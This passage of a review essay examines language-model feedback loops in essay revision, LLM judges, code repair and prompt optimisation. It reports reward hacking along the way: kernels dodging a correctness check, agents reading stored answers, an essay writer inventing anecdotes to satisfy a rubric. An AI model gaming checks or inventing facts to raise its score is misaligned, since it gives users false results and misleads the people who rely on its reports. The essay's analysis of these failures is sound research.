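A loop can also do harm when its score is accurate. Pan and colleagues contrast their result with *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Alexander Pan and three co-authors. In that study, a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement from simulated people. Engagement rose, but the tweets also became more toxic. A more accurate measure of engagement would not have prevented this, because toxicity was a separate quality that the loop was not designed to control.

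One of the GPT-4 essay sequences, on happiness, has a similar problem. The judge asked for personal anecdotes, so the writer invented a difficult semester "during my college years", and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. When the judge asked for more examples, the writer invented a friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. These additions may have made the essay more vivid, but they were false, and the rubric had no criterion for truth.

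Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found unwanted changes even when the feedback came from human experts. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise them using the experts' comments. They compared the results with the students' own revisions, which were based on the same comments. The models changed the vocabulary and meaning much more than the students did, and moved different essays in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%, which made the essays less personal.

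In one essay, a student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the reason while keeping the conclusion.

Some changes of meaning may have come from following the experts' comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. But the models also changed the essays when they had no expert comments, and emotional language shifted more in that case. In a separate experiment, people who had a model write much of their essay found it less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote alone found theirs. A satisfaction score would not have shown this difference, because the two groups were about equally satisfied.

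### Refined writing and human readers

People often prefer refined text. In *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model revised scientific papers to suit another model's rubric, and human experts preferred the revised paper to the original 79% of the time. The system had searched for rubric criteria that predicted how often papers would later be cited, so the rubric was based on some outside evidence and not just a model's opinion of good writing. The revising model also had instructions not to change the experimental results.

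Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, checked individual repairs. DeepSeek-R1 reviewed papers that a related system had written, and DeepSeek-V3 revised the rejected ones. The average review score rose from 5.79 to 6.09. Human annotators judged 174 problems from the reviews that rewriting could have fixed, and found that 81 (47%) had improved. This is evidence that some of the rise reflected real improvement, but the annotators checked only problems the reviewer had noticed, so they would not have found errors it missed or new faults elsewhere in the paper.

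The same reviewer preferred model-written papers to human ones on the same topics. When Li and colleagues showed annotators the 15 pairs with the largest score differences, the annotators chose the human paper 57% of the time and the model's 33%. These extreme pairs probably exaggerate the disagreement. Still, the reviewer's preference is hard to defend, because the model-written papers reported results that the system had predicted without running experiments.

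In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), a judge guided four rounds of revision to patent drafts. Its average score for drafts by a model in a low-reasoning setting rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10. Only telling the model to improve the drafts raised the score to 6.33, so most of the gain did not depend on the judge's feedback. A patent attorney also scored 22 drafts, and the judge's scores were 1.85 points higher on average. The judge's and attorney's scores correlated strongly for the quality of the figures (0.83) but hardly correlated for how well an application would survive examination (0.04). This makes the judge's advice on surviving examination much harder to trust, although the comparison tested the judge's agreement with an expert, not whether revision improved the drafts.

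In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) tested how much feedback improves a project beyond what further work alone does. Seven models wrote projects that included code and a short paper, and each model graded projects by all seven. After two revisions, projects graded by the six models other than the writer scored 73% with feedback and 65% without it. Feedback hardly helped the best writer, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 94% with it and 93% without.

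Feedback also broke some projects that had worked. The number of Gemini 3.8 Flash's projects that ran correctly fell from 17 of 21 to 12. About half of the score changes in the final round were no larger than the differences between a grader's repeated scores for the same project, so many apparent improvements could have been noise. Alexander also planted seven faults, one at a time, in a high-scoring project. Only one, replacing real data with simulated data, lowered the scores substantially.

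A judge trained on human editing might give better advice. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained models on edits to score writing, and nine professional writers helped validate them. The method improved AI-written text, but the paper concludes that the results were still far from expert quality.

### Do models still favour their own writing?

In essay editing, a person writes the original and the model writes the revisions, so a judge that prefers its own model's style could favour almost any rewrite. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many earlier tests did not separate this preference from real differences in quality, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answer to a weak model's.

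*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as judges of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no preference.

Ranking and scoring can also give opposite results about whether a model favors its own answers. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still rank them above the others. Removing the rubric hardly changed the judges' average preference for their own answers.

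Alexander found a similar spread in scores. Models gave their own final projects about 9 percentage points more than other graders did, but the difference ranged from 37 points more for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7 points less for Claude Opus 5.5. Models that graded their own projects leniently tended to grade everyone's leniently, so some of this spread was general leniency or strictness.

Comparisons with human writing are closer to the essay-editing case. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had people and a model score stories without knowing who had written them. The model's scores differed from the human ones on all 11 aspects of creativity and favoured AI-written stories. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the weakest of four judges, Qwen3.5-27B, preferred another model's stories and encyclopaedia text to expert human writing, while the other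 three preferred the human writing. A judge can therefore favour AI text it did not write, but stronger judges do not always do so.

A model could also resist corrections to its own work when revising. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this on drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write everything in capital letters. A program confirmed that a small edit would fix the error. Then either the model that wrote the draft, in its original conversation, or a different model, in a new conversation, decided whether to accept the edit.

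Across 85 drafts, the writers rejected 15.3% of the correct edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some rejections were reasonable, such as the rejection of an edit that added a required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme. The four models were mid-tier, and some of the other models were much stricter than others, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

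These results suggest that a model can overrate its own writing and still correct it readily. But the studies of judging mostly used open-ended writing, while Guey and Bougault used errors that a program could check, so the difference may come from the task rather than from whether the model is judging or correcting. Testing the same model in both roles on the same essays would show which matters.

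## Program repair: tests that miss errors or reject correct code

Tests look like ideal feedback for program repair. Readers can disagree about whether an essay has improved, but a program either returns the right result for a given input or it does not. A test checks that result regardless of the program's style, and when it fails, the reviser can see the input, the expected output and the actual output.

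A test suite covers only a few of the possible inputs, and its author can get the expected outputs wrong. A weak suite passes incorrect code because no test uses an input on which the code fails, while an over-specific suite rejects correct code because it requires something the task does not. The exact-length experiment avoided both problems because the checker's rules fully defined the task.

### A worked example

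The following Python function is an invented example. It should return the median of a list, which is the middle value in sorted order, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even length.

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function ignores the rule for even lengths. For the list [1, 2, 3, 10] it returns 3, but the median is 2.5.

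Suppose the test suite contains only lists of odd length, such as [3, 1, 2]. Every test passes, and a critic explaining this result will write that the function sorts the values and picks the middle one, so it needs no changes. The loop then stops without fixing the fault.

Adding one test with a list of even length may not help. For [1, 2] the function returns 2 and the expected output is 1.5. The critic could conclude that the function should average all the values when the length is even, since that also gives 1.5. If the reviser makes this change, every test passes, but the function now returns 4 for [1, 2, 3, 10], which is further from the median of 2.5 than before. A capable model would probably not make this mistake with a median. On a less familiar task, though, the failed test would fit the correct and incorrect explanations equally well.

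An over-specific test can reject correct code. Suppose a function correctly returns 2.5 as the median of [1, 2, 3, 10], but the test's author preferred the lower of the two middle values and gave 2 as the expected output. The critic reports that the function wrongly takes an average. A reviser that follows this advice replaces the correct code with wrong code that passes the suite.

### Reflexion and its self-written tests

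Both kinds of failure probably affected *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential repair loop. GPT-4 wrote a program and up to six tests for it. If the program failed any of them, the model wrote an explanation of what had gone wrong, stored it in memory and tried again. The loop ended when the program passed the model's own tests or the attempts ran out. The program counted as correct only if it then passed the benchmark's tests, which the model never saw.

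The table shows the results, in percent, on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The last two columns compare the model's own tests with the benchmark's.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed the model's tests | Right programs among those that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1.4 | 40 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16.3 | 59 |
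| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13 | 37 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16 | 51 |

Reflexion improved results on every benchmark except MBPP in Python. Shinn and colleagues attribute this exception to the model's own tests accepting incorrect programs. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

False acceptances can explain why Reflexion did not improve on GPT-4's single-attempt score on MBPP, but they do not easily explain why it scored 3 points lower. If the loop accepts a wrong first draft, the result is the same as with a single attempt. To lower the score, the loop must have replaced some correct programs with wrong ones, unless the difference is just variation between runs. The false-acceptance rate was also about 16% on MBPP in Rust, where the score rose.

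False alarms are a likely cause of the loss. On MBPP in Python, 59% of the programs that failed the model's own tests were correct, so most of the failures it tried to explain were not due to errors in the program. GPT-4 also started with more correct programs in Python than in Rust, so revision had more correct programs to break and fewer incorrect ones to fix. The rates cannot confirm this explanation because they do not count the correct programs that revision broke.

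Shinn and colleagues considered false alarms less serious than false acceptances, because a model that receives a false alarm may recognize that the test is wrong and keep its program, whereas a false acceptance ends the loop at once. This argument is reasonable if the model can distinguish a bad test from a bad program, but it may not be able to here because it wrote both.

Tests still did more good than harm on the 50 hardest Rust problems. With explanations but no tests, the score fell from 60% to 52%, because the model could not tell when to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. The score stayed at 60% with tests alone and rose to 68% with both. Each 8-point difference is four problems, so these figures are suggestive at best. A much weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without Reflexion.

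### Correct tests with wrong explanations

A reliable test can show that a program is wrong without showing why. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, isolated this problem by giving the models the same tests they used to judge success. Any program that passed therefore counted as correct, and only the written explanation of a failure could mislead the model revising the program.

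One study compared repairing drafts with using the same total number of attempts to write fresh ones. On 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many drafts and repaired each one once. Ten drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh drafts. Repairing two drafts ten times each was worse than starting again, solving 0.97 times as many problems as 22 fresh drafts.

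When a weaker model repaired its programs using a stronger model's explanations of the failures, it solved more problems than when it used its own explanations or wrote fresh drafts. This held for every pairing and budget that Olausson and colleagues tried.

They then had 16 programmers explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, with two people working on each. GPT-4 also wrote two explanations for each program, then attempted 25 repairs from every explanation, including the programmers'. The share of repairs that passed was 33.3% with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% with the programmers'. On the hardest problems, it rose from 3.7% to 14.7%.

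On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The programmers expressed doubt in 7 explanations and GPT-4 in none. A confident but wrong diagnosis gives the reviser no sign that the fault may lie elsewhere.

Human explanations reduced the number of failed repairs by 29%. This is near the low end of the range found earlier for correct feedback, although some of the programmers' explanations were wrong.

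Zhang and Kothari's study of newer models, *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), suggests which failures are hardest to diagnose. They gave four models from DeepSeek and OpenAI up to ten attempts at each of 32 problems from the programming practice site LeetCode, chosen because the models had often failed them. After a failure, the model received either the error message or the input with its expected and actual outputs.

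Models trained to reason at length improved more than the others. All four models fixed syntax errors and crashes more easily than mistakes in the logic or the choice of algorithm, probably because an error message often identifies the faulty line, while a wrong output could come from anywhere in the program.

Two features of the study make it hard to say how much the models learned from the failures themselves. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed, so some of the gain could have come from the extra attempts. The feedback on slow programs also included an instruction to use a faster algorithm. When, for 200 problems, Zhang and Kothari added that instruction to the original request, fewer of the models' Java programs ran out of time, even before the models had received any test results.

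### Trying again until the tests pass

If a suite sometimes accepts wrong programs, more attempts cannot fix the problem. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that generate programs until one passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and f the chance that it is wrong and passes. The chance that the accepted program is right is then

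p / (p + f)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so if p is 30% and f is 10%, the accepted program is right 75% of the time however many attempts it took. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt will always do better.

Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then checked them with much larger test suites. The weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. In a small sample of the wrong programs, one was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list.

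Extra attempts can make the accepted programs less reliable across a set of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, an attempt is right 90% of the time and otherwise fails the tests. On a hard task, an attempt is right 2% of the time and wrong but accepted 10% of the time. With one attempt per task, the system accepts right programs for 46% of tasks and wrong ones for 5%. With up to two attempts, it accepts right programs for 51% and wrong ones for 9%. With unlimited attempts, the figures are 58% and 42%, because nearly all the later acceptances are on hard tasks. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, two attempts are best in this hypothetical case.

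Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for each of the four Llama models they plotted. For some it was zero, because not using the model at all was better. When the penalty was small, the best limit was much higher for some models. A minority of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

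These experiments used fresh attempts without feedback. A repair loop that stops at the first pass has the same kind of limit, but its feedback can change p and f. A correct diagnosis should raise the share of passing programs that are right, while one that only explains the failed test, like the wrong theory about the median, could lower it.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Wrong programs are a bigger problem when a feedback loop also rewards them for speed. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and improve kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. An evaluator checked whether each kernel was correct and measured its speed. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

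Some of these speed-ups were false. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a reader on Twitter had examined the published kernels and found a flaw in the evaluation. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana AI confirmed the flaw and said the system had found a weakness in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The evaluator still credited those kernels with speed-ups.

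The system used an evolutionary search, which builds new candidates from the best earlier ones. A kernel that scored well by avoiding the check could therefore influence later kernels, so the error could reinforce itself.

Sakana AI made the evaluation code more robust after the discovery. In September 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. It also presented a revised system that uses language models to screen out incorrect kernels before running them. The developers of KernelBench, an established benchmark for such programs, tightened their tasks and tests too. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways models had gamed the benchmark, such as calling existing PyTorch operations instead of writing a kernel,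 and gives guidance on recognising implausible speed-ups.

These changes could not correct the kernels already published. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared a new system with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the paper started with the fastest kernel marked as correct. If that kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch, the paper rejected it and moved on to the next.

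The problem extends beyond one company's code. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analysed thousands of runs in which three leading models optimised kernels and algorithms. The score available to the models could rise while performance on held-out tasks stayed the same or fell.

### Tests that reject correct code

Over-specific tests can also encourage gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found much more of it on problems whose expected outputs were arbitrary or contradicted the task. An honest solution to such a problem is unlikely to pass.

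SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard benchmark for coding models, contained many over-specific tests. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real software project and a description of a bug. The tests, which the model does not see, come from the developers' own fix. Three experts had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in August 2024.

OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description did not mention. The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

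The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty. Epoch AI, a research institute that describes its own runs of the benchmark on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% but now labels the benchmark as flawed.

One flawed task concerned pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned. A model could fix the fault using a function with a different name and still fail. Another task described one fault in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests also covered two others. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the task because of the other two.

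SWE-bench Verified did not return these failures to the model as feedback. If a repair loop did, a critic would probably take the pylint error about the missing get_annotation as evidence of an incomplete fix, and the reviser would add or rename a function until the error disappeared. The score would rise although the original code worked. The SymPy failures could at least lead the reviser to real faults, but a critic that relied on the description would probably blame the part of the code that was already right.

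OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because models had seen some of its tasks and solutions in training. This made the over-specific tests more misleading, since a model could pass them by remembering details that the task descriptions left out. One task from Django, a web framework, required a parameter called edit_only that its description did not mention. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from its knowledge of Django's later versions. A model that solved the task from the description alone would have failed the test.

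OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers found that some tests were too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers identified the second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%, so automated reviews may miss some of the weak tests that people notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an overly strict hidden test that required two spaces when the task asked for one.

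### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code can pass a sound test suite and still be unsuitable for a real project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed changes that five models had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected many of these changes. They also reviewed the original human fixes for comparison.

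The software company Cognition built a benchmark around this standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria for accepting a solution. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as readability, some of which a language model judges without running the code.

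The developers tried to catch both kinds of faulty test before using a task. Each task's author wrote a deliberately wrong solution to see whether it would pass, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail. For complex tasks, a language model can adjust the tests to fit harmless differences such as a function's name. The benchmark also runs model-written tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes both before and after the repair gives no evidence that the repair worked. This check would be useful for a system like Reflexion, although it could still accept a test that demands the wrong output.

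Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If the request describes a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the model should fix it in both places. An incomplete repair would pass a test suite that covers only the reported part. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted. Closer review often found rare cases that the accepted code handled wrongly, and in one project an automated audit found a security hole. Acceptance by a maintainer is a broader standard than passing tests, but these cases show that maintainers miss errors too.

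The standard can also look over-specific. In one FrontierCode task, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a warning through a new logging function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical to that of the preferred solution, but the change failed an essential criterion because a later edit to the logging function could separate the lines. That is a sensible objection for a maintainer to raise, but a reviser told only that its change had failed could not infer it, because the program behaved correctly.

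Outsiders cannot check most of these judgments, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models do not train on them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked answers and a separate score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A developer could publish much of this without releasing the tasks, though the unstated requirements would be hard to describe without revealing some of the answers.

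## Prompt optimisation: automatic edits that follow a faulty score

A *prompt optimiser* revises the instructions that a model receives before every task, so one bad edit can affect every later output. When a repair loop accepts a wrong program, the damage is limited to that program.

In the basic method, the system runs a prompt on test cases and scores the outputs. A language model reads the failures, describes their cause in words, and edits the prompt to fix it. The system then runs the new prompt and keeps it if the score has risen.

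### GEPA and reliable scores

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prominent optimiser of this kind. As Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe it, the system divides its examples into a feedback set and a selection set, then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool that at first holds only the original.
2. It runs the prompt on a few feedback examples and records the scores, the model's reasoning and any messages from the evaluator, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items.
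3. A language model reads this record, works out which instructions caused the failures and writes a new prompt.
4. The system runs the new prompt on the same few examples and discards it if the average score has not risen.
5. It scores a surviving prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set. In step 1, it samples from the prompts that do best on at least one selection example, favouring those that lead on more examples. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the system always edited the prompt with the highest average.

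One of the original prompts only told a model to write a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found. GEPA's version explained that the second search should look for what the first had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the query should name the region.

The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, including competition mathematics, questions that require several documents, and instructions that a program can check.

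| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, which trains the model's weights | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA ran the system about 3,900 times per benchmark on average, while GRPO ran it 24,000 times. GRPO did better on one benchmark, the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

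Some of GEPA's gain may come from trying many prompts. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested a control that never diagnoses a failure. It repeatedly shows a model a few random examples, asks it to write a prompt and scores that prompt, then keeps the best one. With GPT-4.1 mini, the control matched GEPA's average on the same six benchmarks with 55% fewer runs. GEPA was still 6 points ahead on the multi-document questions and led on one of the mathematics tests. The control's average came from a single run, so the tie is approximate.

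### GEPA with a noisy judge

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA with a less reliable score. Their agent searched a collection of news articles and wrote reports with citations, and language models judged whether each cited source supported its claim. GEPA used 24 tasks for feedback and 24 for selection. The researchers then tested the winning prompt on 500 tasks about other topics.

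On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.202 on the selection tasks but only 0.079 on the held-out ones. Lumer and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the winner's curse, since GEPA had chosen the best of seven prompts on 24 noisily judged tasks. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but it gained only 0.090 on those questions, which suggests that memorisation was not the main cause. In three separate runs, the gap varied from 0.034 to 0.160.

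They also varied the feedback and measured the gain on 120 held-out tasks. With written comments on each criterion, the gain was 0.075. It was 0.079 when the judge used a coarse three-level scale and 0.059 when the system averaged three judgments. When the optimiser received only one overall number, the score fell by 0.021. Each figure is the mean of two runs, so the first three are too close to rank, but in this test losing the written comments did more harm than using a coarse scale.

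This result may differ from Chen's finding that diagnosis adds little because the model that wrote prompts for Chen's control was given worked examples, which contain far more information than a bare score. The control also tried 20 prompts on the multi-document questions, so luck and selection could contribute more to its result.

### Four faulty scores in production

In Lumer and colleagues' experiment, the optimiser made real progress, but the score overstated it. Wahi's field report describes loops in which the score was consistently wrong in the same direction. These loops revised prompts for reviewing contracts and checking compliance, and a simpler loop tuned a judge of code quality. Together they used ten sets of test cases, nine of them legal or commercial documents.

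In the first case, the edit that deleted the rubric passed the gate because a default score of 3 had a lower mean error than the judge's overly generous ratings. Suppose people rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them perfectly, but its mean error is 1. Giving every program a 3 lowers the mean error to 0.67 but doesn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. A gate that also checked the ranking would have rejected the edit.

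A second loop removed correct rules because of a wrong label. Software converted reviewers' decisions into labels by looking for a particular string in each record. If the string was missing, it labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, and the agent correctly reported this. The judge compared the report with the wrong label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved agreement with the labels but made the agent worse at its job.

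The judge worked correctly, so a better judge would have given the same bad feedback. Comparing the labels with the reviewers' own comments would have exposed the error.

Another judge checked whether the agent's reasons for flagging a clause matched a reviewer's, but it gave too much weight to certain words. The optimiser instructed the agent to begin every explanation with the same passage, which was full of those words. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

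Some of that rise may have corrected earlier scoring mistakes, because Wahi also found that this kind of judge marked sound explanations as failures when they lacked an expected phrase. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because the two rates probably cover different cases. Each compliance set had at most 19 cases, and no single number of cases up to 19 gives both percentages. Either way, the score rose while the agent got no better at finding defects.

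The fourth case is the judge of code quality. After tuning on 15 software directories, it gave the exact reference score for 80% of them, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Wahi presents this as overfitting to a small sample, which is likely part of the cause. But people had scored the 15 directories, and a model had scored the other 39. The percentages correspond to 12 matches out of 15 and 28 out of 54, so the judge matched 16 of the 39 model-scored directories, or 41%. The judge may have fitted the first 15 too closely, or its scores may be closer to people's scores than to the labelling model's.

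### Reasons before the score

Wahi tried to improve the same judge by rewriting its instructions over six rounds. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of directories.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches, out of 54 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
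| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for similar leaks in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

In the last round, Wahi left the rubric unchanged and only asked the judge to give its reasons before its score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore changes to a rubric but cannot avoid the effect of the output order. A language model writes from left to right, so a score that comes first cannot depend on the reasons that follow it.

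The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The new order produced five more matches than the previous round and three more than the original rubric. Even if no directory changed from a match to a mismatch, five changes in one direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The fall in mean error also gives some support. But because a model made the labels for the 39 directories, the new order may have made the judge agree more with that model without making it agree more with people.

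The case against rewriting the rubric is no stronger, since it rests on one developer's four attempts, which did not help on one benchmark. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found nearly the opposite with two other judges. Descriptions of each score and a reference answer were essential for agreement with people, while reasoning added little once the criteria were detailed.

Studies also disagree about whether a model should give its score before or after its reasons. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT rate summaries and chatbot replies. For the coherence of summaries, its ratings had a correlation with human ratings of 0.34 when it gave only a score, 0.56 when it gave the score first and 0.64 when it gave the reasons first. For relevance, the correlations were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.44. Asking for reasons usually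 helped, but neither order was clearly better. Agreement with human ratings improved even when the score came first, so the request for an explanation must have affected the score before the model wrote the explanation.

Asking a model for its score before or after its reasons can also change the score. In *LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024), one version of GPT-4 rated how serious the problems in a set of dialogues were, from 1 to 10. Its average rating was 3.26 when it gave the score first and 5.34 when it gave the reasons first. The researchers did not compare either set of ratings with human ratings, so the experiment does not show which order is more accurate.

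Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found an advantage for the opposite order, with the verdict before the reasons. Two fairly small judge models marked medical and scientific answers as meeting or failing each criterion. Giving the verdict first was most accurate in five of eight comparisons, and models trained on those verdicts did best in 12 of 16. The training benefit was clearest with the smaller judge, perhaps because its reasons were often wrong and misled it when they came first. The reference verdicts came from a vote by three larger models, so this study did not measure agreement with people either.

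Reasons can still help weak judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the reasons altogether often made weaker judges much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the best judges stayed stable or improved slightly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that reasons supported the verdict more often when they came after it. This consistency does not prove that the reasons are sound, because a judge that defends a verdict it has already given would produce the same pattern. An optimiser needs reasons that point to real faults, and matching scores do not measure that. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats the result more cautiously, as a success in one campaign that may not apply to other judges.

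### Fixed checks that outrank the judge

Wahi's main remedy is to stop the judge that grades the edits from making the final decision. The model that diagnoses failures is not allowed to suggest new wording, so that it cannot invent an explanation to justify a preferred edit. Only a coordinating agent can run tests or change the live prompt.

Before the judge sees an edit, software applies four fixed checks. An edit may add at most one example and normally change at most two instructions. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and it must keep the required output format. The judge cannot overrule a failed check. The judge also looks for long passages copied from test cases, a rule that might have caught the memorised answers in Lumer and colleagues' prompt. Some agents had achieved perfect scores by reading stored answers, so Wahi also removed their access to files.

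For sets with at least 20 cases, the system holds some out as a test. The models never see these cases, and the coordinating agent sees only the overall pass rate. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers the similar gains good evidence that the improvement was general, but the held-out gain amounts to only two more passing cases. All seven compliance sets were too small to have any held-out cases.

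Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds. In six of them, an edit passed the fixed checks and the judge, but rerunning the tests showed that it had lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total overstates what the automatic checks achieved, because it includes the deleted rubric, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught. Wahi did not compare the loop with one that lacked these protections.

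A rerun protects the prompt only if the score is right. The edit that deleted the tax rules would have passed because it improved agreement with the labels. Frozen cases would not reveal the error if their labels came from the same faulty software. The fixed checks also don't help when a judge rejects a sound explanation for its wording or treats a stray semicolon as worse than an illegal contract term. Wahi lists both problems as open.

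The protections can even encourage edits that suit the judge. After a rejection, the model that drafts the edits gets up to three attempts and retains the judge's earlier objections. An edit that passes on the third attempt may have improved only in how well it meets that judge's criteria.

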